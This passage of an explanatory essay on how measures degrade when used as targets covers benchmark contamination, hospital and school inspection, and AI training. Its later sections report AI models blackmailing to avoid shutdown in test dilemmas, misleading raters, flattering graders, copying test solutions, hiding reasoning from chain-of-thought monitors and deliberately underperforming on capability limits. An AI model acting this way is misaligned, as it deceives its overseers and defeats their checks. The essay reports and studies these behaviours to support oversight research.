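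The more accurate models generally lost less on the new pictures. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If developers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new pictures were slightly harder. Using only the easiest ones, they reproduced the original scores almost exactly.

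ImageNet may be unusually durable because it has 1,000 categories. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that reuse does less harm when a test has many possible answers, so a yes-or-no test might wear out sooner. Automated searches for the best model settings can also choose settings that only appear better. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some of this problem in about 40% of searches. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), researchers commonly tune their models on the test set, and no earlier study had isolated the effect when every competing model is tuned that way.

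### Contamination and saturation

Language models can wear out a test more directly, because their training data may contain the questions or answers, a problem called contamination. To measure it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write new problems like those in GSM8k, a popular public test. They kept 1,205 problems, matching the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

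Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved over half the new problems. The leading models lost almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the explanation that those models could reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones.

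A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If a model scores 97% on both old and new questions, the test is saturated. If it scores 97% on the old questions and 89% on equally hard new ones, contamination is the more likely problem. New questions of the same difficulty fix only contamination, since a saturated test needs harder questions.

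Some test organizers keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so evaluators can restrict a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as math competitions and news articles. But adding new questions doesn't guarantee that a test will stay useful. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed LiveCodeBench from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. It also removed the 2025 AIME questions and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. VentureBeat attributed the overhaul to tests becoming obsolete almost as fast as models improved.

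A flawed test can look saturated well below 100%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. Many of the flawed problems came with tests that rejected correct programs, for example for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%.

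Models had already seen some of the problems. When OpenAI prompted three models from different companies to recall them, all three could reproduce original solutions or exact details for some. One OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one case, it mentioned in its reasoning a setting that the hidden tests required but the instructions did not, and linked it to a particular version of the software. As scores approached the ceiling, further gains therefore depended more and more on what a model had already seen.

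OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. The Center for AI Safety also adopted it for its public dashboard because models were approaching the ceiling of earlier tests, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But the best score on SWE-Bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the problems were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. Models can still score above 70% despite the broken problems, partly because some of those problems have checks so lax that incomplete work passes.

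OpenAI had found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in the test it replaced. But Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before the audit because some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those models found the answers during the test instead of remembering them from training, so the remedy is to remove the records. As in the job-training program, some of the replacement's weaknesses became clear only after people had started to rely on it.

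### What replacement costs

Replacing a measure makes it harder to compare results over time. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50 (The Decoder), although no model had become worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again in June, upgrading three tests, removing one and changing the weights. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka now lists scores from version 5.0. A score of 50 from January therefore isn't comparable to a 50 on a later version.

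Developers can often solve this problem by running old models on the new test. The Decoder reports that it cost $2,322 to run the January index on GPT-5.2, the most expensive model to test, which is trivial next to the $21 million study of job training. Because Recht and colleagues tested many old models on their new pictures, they could also convert scores from one ImageNet test to the other:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

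A model that scored 75% on the old test should score about 63% on the new one. The conversion works because both tests measure nearly the same ability. There may be no such formula for a change from exam questions to long programming tasks, and evaluators can't run an old model on the new test if the company has withdrawn it.

A hospital that changes its definition of waiting can't treat last year's patients again under the new one, so its managers would have to record both measures for a time to link the old figures to the new. Statisticians do much the same with old and new baskets of goods when they update a price index. Recording both measures costs more and gives staff two sets of rules to follow. The method also fails if staff were already gaming the old measure. In the job-training program, for example, a year of overlap would have linked the new three-month figures to employment rates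 that centers had inflated by choosing when to close cases.

Replacement can also hide failure. Wales lowered its ambulance target twice after missing it, and a government that replaces an embarrassing measure can describe it as worn out. One safeguard is to decide in advance when to retire a measure. Zhang and colleagues kept their test problems private but promised to publish them in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. With such a rule, an organizer can't quietly retire a test because the results are unwelcome, and outsiders can eventually check the questions.

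## Keeping diagnostic measures out of rewards and training

A measure usually stays reliable longer if nobody's pay depends on it. Campbell's refusal to evaluate people was one way to ensure this. Some writers on management have proposed a broader rule that certain measures should be used only to learn how the work is going, never to reward or punish anyone. Developers of AI models have a similar rule against using the same measure to both train and check a model.

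### Deming and Austin

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers in the 1950s, wanted factories to measure a great deal. But in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he told managers to abolish numerical quotas and annual merit ratings. Managers tend to set quotas at what an average worker can do. Faster workers stop when they reach the quota, partly because colleagues press them not to exceed it, and slower workers can reach it only by neglecting quality.

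Deming thought merit ratings mostly reward luck. In his seminars, volunteers dipped a paddle with 50 holes into a box of beads, a fifth of them red, and tried to bring up only white ones. Deming played the manager, praising those who drew few red beads and scolding those who drew many. By chance alone, volunteers draw an average of 10 red beads, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the best and worst of six typically differ by about seven. Workers who know that such differences decide their ratings have reason to fear the figures, and Deming expected frightened people to report false figures.

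His evidence came largely from his consulting work. England's waiting-time targets also cut long waits while managers feared for their jobs, so a complete ban on targets is hard to defend. The English evidence fits much better with the narrower claim that fear distorts the figures a manager needs to learn from.

In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), Robert Austin distinguished motivational measurement, which is meant to change the behavior of the people measured, from informational measurement, which is meant to help an organization plan and improve its work. The same number can serve either purpose. Austin worried that informational measurement tends to become motivational, whatever managers intend.

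Suppose the four-hour hospital records each nurse's infections and promises to use the figures only to train staff. The board then has to promote one of two nurses, and the figures show two infections for one and six for the other. Using the figures would help the board immediately, but would do harm later, when nurses stop recording doubtful cases. The board will therefore be tempted to break even a sincere promise, and nurses who foresee this may leave out doubtful cases from the start. One safeguard is to report figures only for whole wards, so that nobody can use them to judge an individual nurse.

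### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has a stronger safeguard because pilots report incidents to an agency that has no power over them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report such incidents. But the FAA can suspend pilots' licenses, and many pilots did not trust it with their mistakes. So since 1976 it has paid NASA to collect the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

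A pilot writes her name and telephone number on a detachable strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may call her for details. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to her, and remove anything else that could identify her before adding the report to a public database. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report to penalize her unless it concerns an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes it on to the authorities.

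The FAA may still learn of the mistake another way. If radar shows that she climbed 300 feet above her assigned altitude, the agency can find that she broke a rule. But it normally waives the fine or suspension if she can prove with the stamped strip that she reported the incident within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, incompetence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

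This arrangement deals with Austin's problem by keeping the names from the agency that would be tempted to use them. The waiver is a reward, but a pilot earns it by filing a report, and a more flattering account would not increase it.

Like Campbell's cases, however, the reports cannot show how often something happens. If pilots send 500 reports about one airport and 100 about another, they may simply be more willing to report at the first. Pilots also have the most to gain from reporting mistakes that the FAA has probably already noticed. The system is good for finding hazards to investigate, but not for ranking airlines.

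### Paying for attendance in Uganda

Removing the stakes can also leave people with little reason to collect a measure. Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues (*Pay for locally monitored performance?*, 2018) tested this in 85 rural government primary schools in Uganda, where about 26% of teachers were absent on a typical day before the trial. In 45 of the schools, the researchers asked head teachers to report every teacher's attendance daily by mobile phone. In 25 of these, chosen at random, teachers also earned a bonus of about 12% of their monthly salary if the head teacher had marked them present on four randomly selected days that month. The other 40 schools had no reporting scheme.

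The researchers checked attendance themselves on unannounced visits. They used separate staff and told schools that the results would have no consequences for anyone.

Reporting alone did not improve attendance. With the bonus, teachers were about eight percentage points more likely to be present than in schools without the scheme, and the effect did not fade over three school terms. Head teachers also sent reports more often. The table shows how often the reports misled an official or left her uninformed about an absence.

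| Share of all teacher-days checked | Reports only | Reports and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, but reported as present | 7% | 8% |
| Absent, with no report | 16% | 7% |

The researchers estimate that an official who relied on the reports, and assumed teachers were present when no report arrived, would be wrong 6.7 percentage points less often in the bonus schools. They conclude that, contrary to Campbell's law, tying pay to a measure can improve both the work and the information.

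The conclusion about teachers' work is stronger than the one about information. Teachers in the bonus schools were present about nine points more often than in the schools with reports alone, so an official who ignored the reports and assumed that everyone was present would also have been wrong about nine points less often. The false reports in the bonus schools also came from fewer absences. If absence in the schools with reports alone had stayed at 26%, head teachers there would have marked an absent teacher present 27% of the time, against 47% in the bonus schools. An earlier version of the paper, *Pay for Locally Monitored Performance?* (2016), found that the bonus raised reported attendance by 15 points and actual attendance by only nine, perhaps partly because head teachers filed more reports.

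The pressure Campbell described was probably present, then, but it did not cancel the benefit. Cilliers and colleagues suggest that the bonus gave head teachers bargaining power, because they could offer a good report, now worth money, in return for attendance. In their model, this works only if coming to school is not too burdensome for the teacher and checking attendance is not too burdensome for the head teacher. They cite a Kenyan scheme in which head teachers also decided on rewards, but overstated attendance while teachers came no more often than before.

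Pupils in the Ugandan bonus schools were less likely to drop out. The researchers estimate that the extra schooling is worth $1,649 per school in future earnings, compared with $597 paid in bonuses. They could not tell whether pupils learned more, because the pupils who stayed in school differed between the groups.

The trial is good evidence against a rule that no measure should ever affect pay. But without the spot-checks, which didn't affect anyone's pay, nobody could have known how accurate the paid reports were.

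### Training on cases like the test

A test changes a model only if its results influence training, so a developer can run as many private tests as she likes without frightening anyone into hiding mistakes. But she faces the temptation that Austin described, because when a test reveals bad behavior, the quickest way to improve the result is to train the model on similar cases.

Anthropic tried training against a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "obvious first step". The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on responses in which the AI behaved well. They also tried very different training data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice.

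| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, but training on advice did, with far less data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

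They do not reject it in every case. If a trick gets a model to ignore its safety rules, training on that trick is sensible, because the trick is the whole problem. But the dilemmas were meant to stand for a much wider range of behavior, as exam questions stand for a wider body of knowledge. If teachers drilled pupils on the 20 questions in Lazear's exam, the pupils' scores would similarly reveal little about whether they knew the other 80 facts.

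### Keeping monitors out of training

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers use automatic monitors to check it for signs of misbehavior. Training a model against such a monitor can make its reasoning less informative. OpenAI's policy is not to grade this reasoning in training. But in a May 2026 statement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, it announced that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models. A new system that scans training runs for this mistake had found the cases. OpenAI kept the policy and reported no clear sign of damage.

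The safety organization Redwood Research examined that conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had found that giving the grader access to the reasoning made little measurable difference to its scores, and that a measure of how well monitors worked on the models stayed fairly constant. The reviewer judged that these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern, but still worried about an effect too small or rare for either check to detect, since a company trains on so many episodes that even slight pressure might matter.

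Anthropic had disclosed a larger breach earlier in 2026. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

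An engineer could have caught the largest of these errors by reading exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If the error affects 8% of episodes, this audit has about one chance in 4,000 of missing it. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the same audit has only about a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

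These breaches could happen without the temptation that Austin described. Many teams build training tasks in parallel, and any one of them can cause a breach by connecting a grader to the wrong text. The split between training and evaluation therefore needs its own regular checks.

Even perfect compliance might not keep a model's reasoning informative. The review of OpenAI's disclosure points out that training on a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, and that later models may inherit those changes if they learn from its output. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and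 training on text from other models could increase their control over it. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### The dispute over interpretability tools

Developers use interpretability tools to look for signs of misbehavior in the network's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. A common one is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize, for example, the activity that accompanies a false statement. Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever use such tools as a source of reward.

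The case against training on a probe's readings resembles the case for protecting a model's written reasoning. A model could avoid the probe's penalty by making fewer false statements or by representing them in a way the probe no longer recognizes, and the readings would look equally good in both cases. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on this kind of signal "the most forbidden technique". Redwood Research warns that it makes the tool much less useful for monitoring.

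Supporters, including researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, reply that rewards based only on behavior are also easy to exploit. A human rater can't see whether a model believes its confident answer, but a probe may pick up some evidence of this. Developers could also train on one tool and keep others for checking, though, as with using several indicators, this helps only if the tools have different weaknesses.

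Experiments can settle part of this dispute. A team could train a model with one probe, then test whether other kinds of probes, held back from training, still detect statements that people have independently verified to be false. If they do, that would support using the first probe to train that model, but it would not guarantee that the other probes would keep working after much longer training.

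### Choosing a training method by its score

A developer can leave an evaluation out of training and still optimize for it by using the results to choose among training methods. If the chosen method scored best only by chance, testing it on new scenarios will reveal this, as with any reused test set.

Fresh scenarios of the same kind will not help if the methods differ in how well they hide misbehavior. Suppose one method makes a model behave better everywhere, and another makes it behave well only when it recognizes a test. If the second scores better, the developer will choose it, even though the developer never trained on test results. Redwood Research similarly warns that developers who select against the reward hacking they observe may end up with a model whose cheating is harder to notice.

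The advice data in Anthropic's experiments went through some of this selection. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and call this iteration one of the most important parts of the work. Their separate audits are therefore more convincing than the low score on the dilemmas. But if the team had then used the audit results to choose among further versions, the audits would gradually have lost that advantage.

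Information leaks more slowly this way than through direct training, in which a grader may score many thousands of responses. A developer who compares 20 methods learns only which one did best. She can slow the leak further by using one evaluation for everyday choices and reserving another for deciding whether to release the model. But if the model fails the reserved evaluation, she has to change something and test again, so she will eventually need a new reserved evaluation.

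### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss turning one of their best diagnostic measures into a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word or piece of a word in a text of length *N*, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower perplexity. The expression inside the brackets is the loss, which developers reduce during pretraining.

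On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

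Such a limit reverses the usual incentive for gaming, because a company that wants to keep advancing has a reason to make its model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity because it gives some real words a probability of zero. A milder version would also work. If a model gave one word in every hundred a millionth of the probability it would otherwise have given it, its perplexity would rise by about 15%, although its other predictions would be as good as before.

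An auditor would easily notice a missing letter. But a company might also change how it divides text into pieces or train its model to predict several words at once, and it could have good technical reasons for either change. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They still favor the proposal because they expect the worst gaming to be noticed and the standard to improve.

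Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an "excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing.

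He also objected that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. OpenAI's own figures support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

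Kaplan's remaining concern is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, as the multitask model predicts. He thinks this could carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company could not hide progress on these just by altering its pretraining. If these measures also became limits, however, the company would have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests. An auditor could check for this with extra tests that did not count toward the limit. But the auditor could hardly ignore an extra test that showed a model was far more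 capable than its official scores implied, so developers would soon treat that test as part of the limit.

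## Human judgement by inspectors and raters

Anyone who sets a target or writes a test has to decide in advance what to count. A person who judges the work directly can notice things nobody thought to count and give less weight to a number that looks gamed. An inspector who walks through the hospital with the four-hour target will see that some of its "beds" are trolleys in a hallway. For similar reasons, Campbell wanted evaluators to distrust figures that staff and clients contradicted, and Bevan and Hood wanted inspectors to visit hospitals in person.

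But judges disagree with each other and have favorites, and the people or models they judge can learn to please them.

### Bonuses based on a supervisor's judgement

Suppose the hospital wants to pay a doctor for good care, which her supervisor can recognize but nobody could prove in court. A court can enforce a bonus for the four-hour share because it can check the figure, but a bonus for good care depends on the hospital's honesty, since the hospital could call her work poor and keep the money. In Baker and colleagues' model, an employer keeps such a promise only if breaking it would cost more in the long run than paying the bonus, because a worker it has cheated will never trust its judgement again.

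In a made-up example, the doctor may achieve a success worth £10,000 to the hospital each year, and raising her chance of success to *a* costs her £10,000 × *a*². The net gain is greatest, at £2,500, when her chance is one half. A bonus of £10,000 for each success that her supervisor recognizes would lead her to choose that chance, and a lower basic salary would offset the cost of the bonus. At a discount rate of 12.5%, £1 a year forever is worth £8 today.

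| | Poor number | Better number |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain with the judged bonus | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Yearly gain with a bonus on the number alone | £1,250 | £1,875 |
| Cost today of losing the doctor's trust | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Saving from refusing to pay one bonus | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Will the hospital keep its promise? | Yes, just | No |

A better number leaves this hospital worse off. The hospital can now manage without the doctor's trust, so she has no reason to believe its promise, and a smaller judged bonus wouldn't be credible either. The yearly gain falls from £2,500 to £1,875. The effect can reverse if the number alone is too poor to make employing her worthwhile. A better number then makes the relationship more valuable, so the hospital can credibly promise a larger judged bonus.

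A supervisor can also use judgement to correct a number. In a second model, the supervisor learns afterwards how easy the number was to raise and pays less if it was easy. The contract has to leave this adjustment vague, so the adjustment again depends on trust.

Baker and colleagues' main example is Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. About half of its workers' pay came from piece rates and the other half from a yearly bonus, which depended on managers' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average. By contrast, mechanics at Sears whose pay depended on repair profits misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs. These cases fit the models, but Lincoln Electric differed from other firms in many ways besides its bonuses.

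### Favoritism

Supervisors in those models judge honestly even if their employers might not pay. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider a supervisor who likes some workers more than others. If η is how much he likes a worker, τ is how much each point of his rating adds to her pay, and λ is the penalty for departing from what management can see for itself, he inflates her rating by

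$$\text{bias} = \frac{\eta\,\tau}{\lambda}$$

A supervisor who adds two points to a friend's rating when each point is worth £100 might add four when each is worth £200, which raises the friend's unearned pay from £200 to £800. Stronger incentives therefore make the supervisor's judgement less accurate, much as Campbell's law predicts for quantitative indicators. Prendergast and Topel cite a study of the US Navy in which supervisors distorted ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

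In their model, the firm often does best to base pay less on the ratings and more on things a supervisor can't distort, such as length of service, even though these are less informative. If workers don't mind risk, and favoritism does the firm more harm than good, the firm should base pay entirely on its own information and use the supervisor's ratings only to assign people to jobs.

Penalizing bias more heavily can discourage honest disagreement. In a 1993 version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel warn that monitoring supervisors can turn them into "yes men", because a supervisor who loses money whenever he disagrees with management will report what he thinks management believes. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would give them a similar reason to suppress unusual observations, which may be the most useful ones.

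### How far school inspectors agree

*Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) reports a test of whether inspectors from Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, agree with each other. In each case, two inspectors visited the same primary school on the same day and independently decided whether the school, previously rated good, was still good or needed a full inspection. They agreed in 22 of 24 cases, while chance would have produced agreement about half the time. With so few schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%.

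Inspectors differed more at the start of the day, often because they had interpreted the school leaders' opening account differently. Their views converged as they gathered other kinds of evidence. This suggests that inspectors who heard only the leaders' account would be less reliable. But Ofsted acknowledged that the study tested reliability, not validity. Two inspectors with the same training and handbook could agree and both be wrong, like judges with a shared error.

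The study also left out the decisions with the worst consequences. *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first*, a Schools Week article by a researcher who studies inspectors, points out that nobody had tested the "Inadequate" grade this way and that Ofsted had not repeated the two-inspector design. It also reports that primary schools were about a third more likely to be graded "Inadequate" when the lead inspector was a woman.

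*Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?* (Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims, 2023) also found that Ofsted's permanent inspectors were harsher than its freelance ones. Ofsted did not assign inspectors at random, so some of the differences between inspectors may reflect the schools they visited. The evidence of differences was weaker for secondary schools, possibly because their inspection teams are larger, so the lead inspector's severity matters less.

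Since November 2025, permanent inspectors, or freelancers who were recently permanent inspectors, have led all school inspections. Chantler-Hicks's *Ofsted plans more shadow inspections to test consistency* reports that Ofsted also planned to send senior inspectors to shadow teams and test their consistency.

### Preparing for the visit

Ofsted normally telephones a school the working day before inspectors arrive, so staff have little time to stage anything. But a school knows roughly when its next inspection is due and can prepare for months. Education Uncovered's *Headteacher survey raises yet more questions for Ofsted* describes a survey in which 53% of heads disagreed that they had spent "just a little time preparing", and 42% disagreed strongly.

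Preparation is useful if it leads a school to fix a real problem, but wasteful if teachers write elaborate lesson plans that only the inspector will read. The University of Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards*, which draws on 435 documents and discussions with people in the field, concludes that fear and "performative compliance" have become entrenched in English inspection. Neither source shows how much of the preparation helps pupils.

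Changes that make inspection less frightening may also reduce what inspectors learn. From September 2026, a wider range of school leaders can accompany inspectors on walks through lessons, and inspectors meet leaders regularly to share what they have seen and heard, according to Ofsted's *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates to education* (2026). Leaders can then correct a misunderstanding before it affects a grade. But a teacher may be less willing to mention a problem while a senior colleague is listening, and hearing about problems from staff is one of the main advantages of a visit.

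### From one word to a report card

In September 2024, the government abolished the single overall grade that Ofsted gave each school, such as "Good" or "Inadequate". The change followed a coroner's finding that the inspection process had contributed to the death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry, according to the Department for Education's *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform*. Report cards, introduced in November 2025, grade at least six areas of a school's work on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", with "expected standard" in the middle.

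Report cards are meant to show differences within a school that a one-word judgement hides. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of schools got a mixture of grades in the first 921 full inspections. But *Revealed* (2026), an investigation by the education magazine Tes, found that 5% of schools had both strengths and weaknesses. Both figures can be right if most mixtures combine the expected standard with grades only above it or only below it.

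Ofsted's percentages imply that about 57% of schools would have both a strength (a grade above the expected standard) and a weakness (a grade below it) if the six grades were unrelated. A well-run school is likely to do well in several areas, but inspectors may also form a general impression and apply it to every area, like the children who rated their classmates in Campbell and Fiske's example. Ofsted could test for this by having different inspectors grade different areas of the same school without conferring.

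*What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that, after more than 3,000 inspections, schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behavior. These schools may be worse, or inspectors may not allow enough for the difficulties disadvantaged pupils face. An inspector can in principle allow for those difficulties better than a league table can, but the correlation doesn't show whether inspectors do.

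### Sycophancy and misled raters

The people who rate AI models see much less than a school inspector does. A rater typically reads one or two responses, spends a few minutes on them, and never learns what happened to someone who followed the advice.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that whether a response matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred in existing human preference data. They also tested a reward model trained on human preferences, using questions from users with a mistaken belief. The model scored a well-written response that agreed with the mistake higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

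OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the same weakness in everyday use. The company withdrew it within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main reward's check on sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because standard evaluations were good and users in a trial seemed to like it. A few people who had time to explore the model noticed a problem that many more quick approvals had hidden. The company later said that such impressions could block a launch even when the metrics were good.

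Raters can also reward errors they would reject if they noticed them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win evaluators' approval on two tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training did not make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

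The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the simple tests evaluators were likely to try. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. Approval was the proxy reward, and in these experiments it was easier to get by making errors harder to find than by removing them.

### Rankings by human vote

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, uses ratings like these. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses.

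*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, the scores differed by 17 points through luck alone.

If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the site's scale, that is equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against an equally good opponent. The advantage is larger if the versions differ in style, because the company can pick the one whose style voters like most. The researchers recommended that the site limit private testing and stop letting companies withdraw scores. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

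Voters who are strangers are hard to bribe, and a company can't memorize the test because each visitor brings a new prompt. But these protections don't prevent selective reporting, which is a problem with the ranking's rules, not the voters' judgement.

### Rubrics scored by language models

A rubric is meant to make judgement more consistent by listing what a good response should contain. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a language model checks which ones a response meets. Other developers use scores like these as rewards in training, so they can train models on tasks with no single right answer.

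In *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019), Ofsted considered a similar method for schools. It acknowledged that inspectors would agree more often if they answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. But it thought this was a poor use of human intelligence, because inspections would become more reliable but less valid.

A model can exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. Suppose a rubric for advice on chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking when the pain began and 2 for mentioning aspirin. A response that does all three but doesn't mention the ambulance until the ninth of twelve paragraphs gets all 10 points, though a frightened user may never read that far. A doctor would see the problem at once, but the grader will miss it unless the rubric has a criterion for it.

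Models can also flatter the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes models that learned to open with praise for the user's question and add sentences explaining how good their answer was. The researchers examined these exploits and wrote another rubric that penalized them. The Chinese company Moonshot adopted similar rules for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Such rules work for tricks that somebody has noticed, but Wang and colleagues list subtler ones, including concealing errors and complying selectively with the criteria.

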